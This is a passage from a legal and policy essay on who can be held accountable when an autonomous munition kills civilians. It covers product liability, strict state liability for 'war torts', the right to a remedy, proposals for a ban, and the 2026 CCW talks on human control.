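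Her other objection is that a defect would be hard to prove. When a car's brakes fail, a court can infer a defect, because sound brakes do not normally fail. A civilian's death does not prove that a weapon malfunctioned, since the law of war permits some incidental civilian deaths. That objection holds for bystanders killed near a tank, but here the munition targeted the bus itself. The families' main difficulty is that the munition may have worked exactly as designed. If its software misidentifies one bus in fifty as an armoured vehicle, every copy has the same weakness, and the families must argue that the design itself is defective.

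A design is defective if it creates a foreseeable and unreasonable risk that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. Under the consumer-expectations test, a court considers whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect. Docherty notes that American courts have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for this test, so they would probably not apply it to an autonomous munition.

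Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the product's dangers against its benefits and may consider safer alternatives and the maker's warnings. Docherty expects the company to count the protection of its customer's soldiers as a benefit, although the law of war puts the protection of civilians first. She also thinks warnings would be of little use, because everyone knows a weapon is dangerous and nobody could warn specifically about unpredictable behaviour.

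She adds that there would be few similar weapons for comparison until the technology spread, but the Red Cross says the weapons are now spreading fast. The families could compare the munition with a rival that mistakes fewer buses for targets, or with a version that has a video link and a person who confirms each target. They would still need expensive experts and access to software that the government might call a state secret.

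Courts could also decide that the company is the wrong defendant. Docherty cites American cases that protected the makers of custom-built trains and factory equipment because the customer had set the requirements. By the same reasoning, responsibility for the munition would fall on the army, which the families cannot sue.

### Paying without proof of fault

A state could avoid most of these disputes by paying for any civilian harm that its autonomous weapons cause, without requiring proof of a defect or negligence. The United States compensates people injured by vaccines in this way. Human Rights Watch objects that few governments would agree to such a scheme for weapons. It also argues that no-fault schemes exist to keep risky but socially valuable products in use, and that these weapons may not be valuable enough to justify one. Its third objection is that compensation is not accountability,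 which for Docherty includes deterrence, moral blame, and recognition by society and the offender that the victim was wronged.

The doubt that governments will pay does little to support a ban, since a government that refuses to pay for a weapon's mistakes is unlikely to give up the weapon. Some governments already pay voluntarily. According to Crootof, the United States paid about $32 million between 2001 and spring 2007 to civilians injured in Afghanistan and Iraq and to the families of those killed. The objection about accountability is more serious, and her article offers an answer to it.

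Crootof agrees with Docherty that no one can be convicted when nobody intended or recklessly risked the harm. She also opposes convicting commanders for negligence, because fatal mistakes are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal. She proposes borrowing from tort law, which makes people compensate those they wrong. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible, whether or not anyone committed a crime. For autonomous weapons, she would make this liability strict, so a state would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

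One reason to make states pay without fault is that the families could almost never prove who had been careless in designing, making or using such a complex weapon. Another is that a state that had to pay only when it was careless could use the weapons as often as it liked, provided it met the required standard of care. If it had to pay for every accident, it would also have a reason to use them less and to keep them away from civilians. This incentive answers Docherty's claim that paying without fault does little to deter, and it applies even to a first, unforeseeable error. But its strength depends on the size of the payments. At the rates Briscoe reported for Flight 655, the 12 deaths on the bus would cost between $1.8 million and $3.6 million, which a large military could easily afford unless such errors were frequent.

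Crootof separates fault, which a state can accept by paying, from guilt, which requires moral blame. She suggests the United States was willing to pay for Flight 655 but unwilling to admit fault while Iran was accusing it of a crime and a massacre. Under the law of state responsibility, reparation can include an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology, so her scheme could give victims some of the recognition Docherty wants. It could not give them retribution, but a criminal court could not do so either if the error was unforeseeable.

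Getting a state to pay would be harder. A state can contest a court's jurisdiction, as the United States did at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. Crootof also leaves open whether the new rules would come from a treaty, custom or states' own policies. A state could also argue that a reasonable mistake about a target does not violate humanitarian law and so is not a war tort. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), a later article with the same main title, addresses the wider problem that nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians suffer it.

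### The right to a remedy

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), also published with the Harvard clinic, treats the accountability gap as a breach of human rights law. If an autonomous weapon kills someone arbitrarily and the law offers no way to hold a person responsible, the state has violated the right to life and failed in its duty to provide a remedy. This applies to policing as well as war, since a police robot might mistake a protester's walking stick for a gun and shoot him. Under UN principles from 1990, senior police officers are responsible if they knew or should have known that officers under them were using unlawful force and did not do everything in their power to stop it. Human Rights Watch thinks this rule fits machines as badly as command responsibility does, particularly if an operator cannot trace how a learning system reached its decision.

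On civil suits, Human Rights Watch again relies on the contractor protections in *Boyle* and *Koohi*. That account predates *Hencely* and fits policing poorly. The protester died in his own country in peacetime, so neither the combatant activities exception nor the foreign country exception would apply. His family would face fewer legal barriers than the families of the bus passengers, but Human Rights Watch does not discuss this difference. It warns that if manufacturers had to pay, operators might use the weapons more freely in dangerous situations. Crootof's proposal avoids this problem by making the state that uses the weapon pay.

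Since the right to a remedy covers more than crimes, a state may owe a remedy even when there is nobody to prosecute. Human Rights Watch's list of forms of reparation includes compensation and guarantees that the violation will not recur. A state that investigated the strike on the bus, admitted the error, paid the families and withdrew the software might therefore satisfy the right to a remedy, even if nobody went to prison.

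## Would a treaty close the gap?

The families of the bus passengers may find nobody to prosecute and nobody they can successfully sue. Docherty wants states to prevent such strikes by treaty. In Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap*, she called for an absolute ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, as she had since 2012. By 2026 she was urging diplomats in Geneva to adopt a text that would permit many autonomous weapons within limits.

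### Why she preferred a ban to regulation

Some supporters of autonomous weapons would allow them only in certain places or for certain purposes. Docherty quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who mentioned attacks on mobile nuclear missile launchers, "where millions of lives were at stake". She answers that armies would be tempted to go beyond such limits, especially in dire circumstances, and again cites cluster munitions. She adds that repressive governments and armed groups could acquire the weapons and override any limits in the software.

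Her point about repressive governments is the weaker of the two, because a government that ignores limits on a weapon would probably ignore a ban too. A ban could restrain such governments only by stopping others from building and selling the weapons.

Docherty also expects a ban to be easier to enforce than regulation. Under a ban, an investigator would have to show only that someone used the weapon. Under regulation, the investigator would also have to show that the use broke the rules, and governments could dispute, for instance, what counts as a populated area. Her argument is convincing for cluster munitions, because the unexploded bomblets they leave behind identify the weapon. But the wreckage beside the bus might look the same whether or not a person had approved the target. An investigator would need the army's records, and might then have to decide whether the human supervision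 was too slight to matter. Docherty's definition therefore brings back the case-by-case disputes she wanted a ban to avoid.

Her argument from accountability is better. Regulation makes some uses lawful, and nobody can be punished for an unforeseeable error during a lawful use. A ban could make the launch an offence. The Convention on Cluster Munitions obliges its parties to impose criminal penalties for what it prohibits, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same. The commander would then be guilty of knowingly launching a forbidden weapon, even if he had no idea it would hit a bus. He would be convicted of using the weapon and not of causing the 12 deaths, but a prosecutor would no longer have to prove what the commander foresaw.

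### Anderson and Waxman's alternative

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue against a ban in a 2013 paper on autonomous weapons subtitled "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can". They expect armies to automate weapons in small steps, with no obvious place for a treaty to draw the line. They also think the states with the most to gain from these weapons would be the least likely to join a ban or comply with it. If automation eventually made attacks more accurate, they argue, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. They would rather have states develop shared standards over time, through legal reviews of weapons and military practice. Human Rights Watch quotes them describing this as "the gradual fostering of widely-held expectations" about proper conduct, whether or not the standards are binding.

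Docherty replies that a binding ban would protect civilians more fully than formal or informal limits on use. She also expects it to stigmatise the weapons, so that even states outside the treaty would hesitate to use them. That is a reasonable answer to the point about states that refuse to join, though it depends on how strong the stigma is. It is not an answer to the point about small steps, because a drone that proposes targets for a person to approve may need only a software change to attack them itself, and an army can buy the first version without breaking any ban.

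The American government also prefers non-binding rules. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which sets out good practices but creates no legal duties. It could still matter in the bus case. If it led armies to test their munitions more carefully and tell commanders the results, a commander would find it harder to say that he had not known of the risk. But the declaration would give the families no right to sue and would create no new crime.

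### The ban on blinding lasers

Docherty cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a weapon before it spreads. States adopted it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they have also discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The protocol forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It shows that governments can outlaw a weapon without waiting for mass casualties, even in a forum that requires consensus.

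The comparison holds less well for the weapons themselves. Armies could give up blinding lasers and keep the lasers they valued, such as those that measure distance or guide bombs, because the protocol defines the banned weapon by the injury it is designed to cause. Autonomy is a way of choosing targets, and armies can add it to drones, missiles and guns they already own. They want it because it works faster than people do and keeps working when radio links fail, so they would lose much more by giving it up. The argument for acting early is also weaker now because the weapons are already in use.

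In one respect, the precedent fits Docherty's later position better than her original one. The 1995 protocol bans only one class of the lasers that might blind someone, and it requires armies to take all feasible precautions, including training, when they use other lasers.

### From a total ban to a treaty with limits

The Human Rights Watch and Harvard clinic report *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) set out a treaty that would create a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It would also prohibit autonomous weapon systems that are unacceptable by their nature and regulate the rest so that people kept control of them. By the time the same two organisations published *An Agenda for Action* (2022), Docherty had shifted her focus to where states should negotiate such a treaty.

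The change is smaller than it looks, because Docherty's ban never covered weapons under effective human supervision. The newer proposal adds duties for those weapons, but it also lets an army send out a weapon that selects its own targets if people have set suitable limits on it. In 2015 Docherty argued against regulation because armies would not keep to such limits. That objection now applies to part of the treaty she supports, and the history of cluster munitions supports it as much as it did then.

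There are still good reasons for the change. A treaty that covers a broader class of weapons is harder for armies to avoid by adding a nominal supervisor. It also lets investigators check whether specific duties were met, such as setting a time limit, whereas under a ban alone they would have to argue about whether control was "meaningful".

### What paragraph 36 would change

Docherty spoke in Geneva on 1 September 2026 to the Group of Governmental Experts, the body of CCW states that drafts text on autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), she urged states to adopt the group's draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and then to agree at the CCW's review conference to start negotiations. She wanted later negotiators to add references to human rights law and a ban on systems that target people.

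She singled out paragraph 36 of the draft, on human judgment and control. It provides for a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether using the weapon complies with the law. It also provides for limits on the type of target and on the operation's time, area and scale. Only a human may change the weapon's targets or mission, and people must be able to deactivate it.

The munition that hit the bus would come under these rules. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on the last day of the session that a system is covered if it itself selects which objects to attack within a class of targets. "Armoured vehicles" is such a class. The munition would not be covered if the commander had picked out a particular formation of tanks. This test avoids any dispute over whether the munition was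 "fully autonomous" in Docherty's sense.

Paragraph 36 does more about effective control than about the other three obstacles to command responsibility that Docherty identified in 2015. A commander who can set the munition's limits and switch it off has far more power over it than one who can only release it. The commander can also prevent some unlawful strikes by switching it off, if someone sees the mistake in time and the link works. If the link fails, a time limit still stops the munition from searching indefinitely.

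The commander's lack of knowledge would remain an obstacle to conviction, but a smaller one. Someone in the chain of command would have to assess the attack, and other paragraphs of the draft require testing in realistic and varied conditions. A court that accepts recklessness as grounds for conviction could convict a commander who learned from the tests that the software sometimes mistook buses for armoured vehicles. But no test reveals every error, so commanders could still be unaware of some.

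Paragraph 36 does not remove the remaining obstacle, which is that a machine commits no crime for which a superior could answer. It also does not make punishing a machine any more sensible. To get round the obstacle, states would have to make it an offence for a person to launch the weapon without the required limits or assessment. An officer who did so would then be directly responsible, and his superior could be liable for failing to stop him if the offence counted as a war crime. The December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), required states to "ensure individual accountability" for the use of these weapons, but in accordance with their existing obligations under the law of war, which leaves the existing crimes unchanged.

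If the commander had obeyed every part of paragraph 36 and the munition had still hit the bus through an unforeseeable error, nobody would be guilty. Paragraph 36 might well make such an error less likely, but it would close the accountability gap only where somebody had neglected a duty and the law made that neglect punishable.

The two main additions that campaigners want would not have saved the bus either. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also proposes restricting all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This restriction would prevent the attack in the paper's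 own example, in which a bus carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. But the invented munition was searching for armoured vehicles, which are military by nature, and it misidentified the bus.

The draft's requirements on predictability and reliability matter more for that kind of mistake. The draft also prohibits using a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. Using a munition with a known tendency to attack buses might be prohibited on a busy road, though perhaps not in a desert.

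### How states read the duty of control

Governments disagreed that week about how much paragraph 36 should require. Panama's delegate said that human control was needed partly to establish who would be legally responsible for a war crime, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Singapore's delegate objected to wording that seemed to require constant control, because in air defence a threat may arrive within seconds and a person may have no time to intervene. This is a fair objection to constant supervision, but not to limits that people set before switching the system on.

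The Red Cross took a middle position, telling delegates that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It insisted that the measures on chain of command, limits and deactivation were a mandatory minimum, but Canada's delegate did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. If Canada is right, a commander could omit one without breaking any rule, and the omission would be of little use to a prosecutor.

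Docherty had asked that "human" apply to both "judgment" and "control". Israel supported changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", because the older phrase might suggest continuous human control over the weapon's operation. Türkiye was still using the new phrase on the last day, when it said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the words set no new legal standard. Docherty had also welcomed a reference to "applicable international law", which could include human rights law. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that In den Bosch replaced it on 3 September with language from the convention's preamble. The new wording resembled a United States proposal and ties the rule more closely to armed conflict. In den Bosch also removed a paragraph from the section on prohibitions because states could not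 agree on how binding its language should be.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but still considered the text a solid basis for negotiation. The agreed text kept the idea of human control, though in weaker words than Docherty had wanted.

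### The November 2026 conference

Support for moving to negotiations had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis, and a year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Support for a binding treaty was broader. Halfway through the review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported for Reuters that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon.

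The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States objected to a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report excerpted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Since the CCW decides by consensus, any one of its 128 parties could block such a mandate.

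The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise in which states agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument". According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate". The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Thöni called it a significant achievement, while Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing".

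Both reactions are understandable. The mandate for the previous three years was to formulate elements of an instrument, and states have now agreed to draft the instrument itself. But a non-binding document would do no more for accountability than the American declaration of 2023. Opponents of a treaty can also refuse consent again in 2028, and in the meantime armies will buy and use more of the weapons.

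Support was broader at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count for the October vote. The count suggests that a different forum could produce a majority for further work, but those 163 states would not necessarily join a treaty, since a resolution of this kind does not bind the states that vote for it.

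### A treaty outside the CCW

Docherty has proposed using such a forum. *An Agenda for Action* recommended that states negotiate either in a process of their own or through the General Assembly, where a minority could not block the text. States negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions in a process of their own. Norway started it after the CCW failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in 2006, and supportive states adopted the convention in Dublin in May 2008. Talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW have lasted 12 years. After the November conference, Farge reported, some observers and former military officials thought states should be ready to consider a new process outside the CCW.

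Russia and the United Kingdom want to keep the subject in the CCW, where the major military powers take part, and Russia argues that moving it elsewhere would be counterproductive. The major powers' participation has limited value, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to accept it. A government can spend years weakening the text and then stay out. A smaller group of states could instead adopt the strong rules Docherty wants, including criminal penalties for commanders who break them.

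However, the states most likely to use autonomous weapons would probably stay out of the treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Treaties can also lose members when states feel threatened. Several European states left the landmine ban over fear of Russia, and ThePrint mentioned their withdrawal as background to the Geneva talks. Still, there is some evidence for the stigma Docherty describes. Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop, although the United States had not joined the convention.

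Stigma of that kind might have kept the munition that hit the bus from being built. But once an American commander had launched it, a treaty that the United States had not joined would do little for the families. He would not have broken any treaty obligation binding on his country, and the families would face the same American courts and the same immunity.
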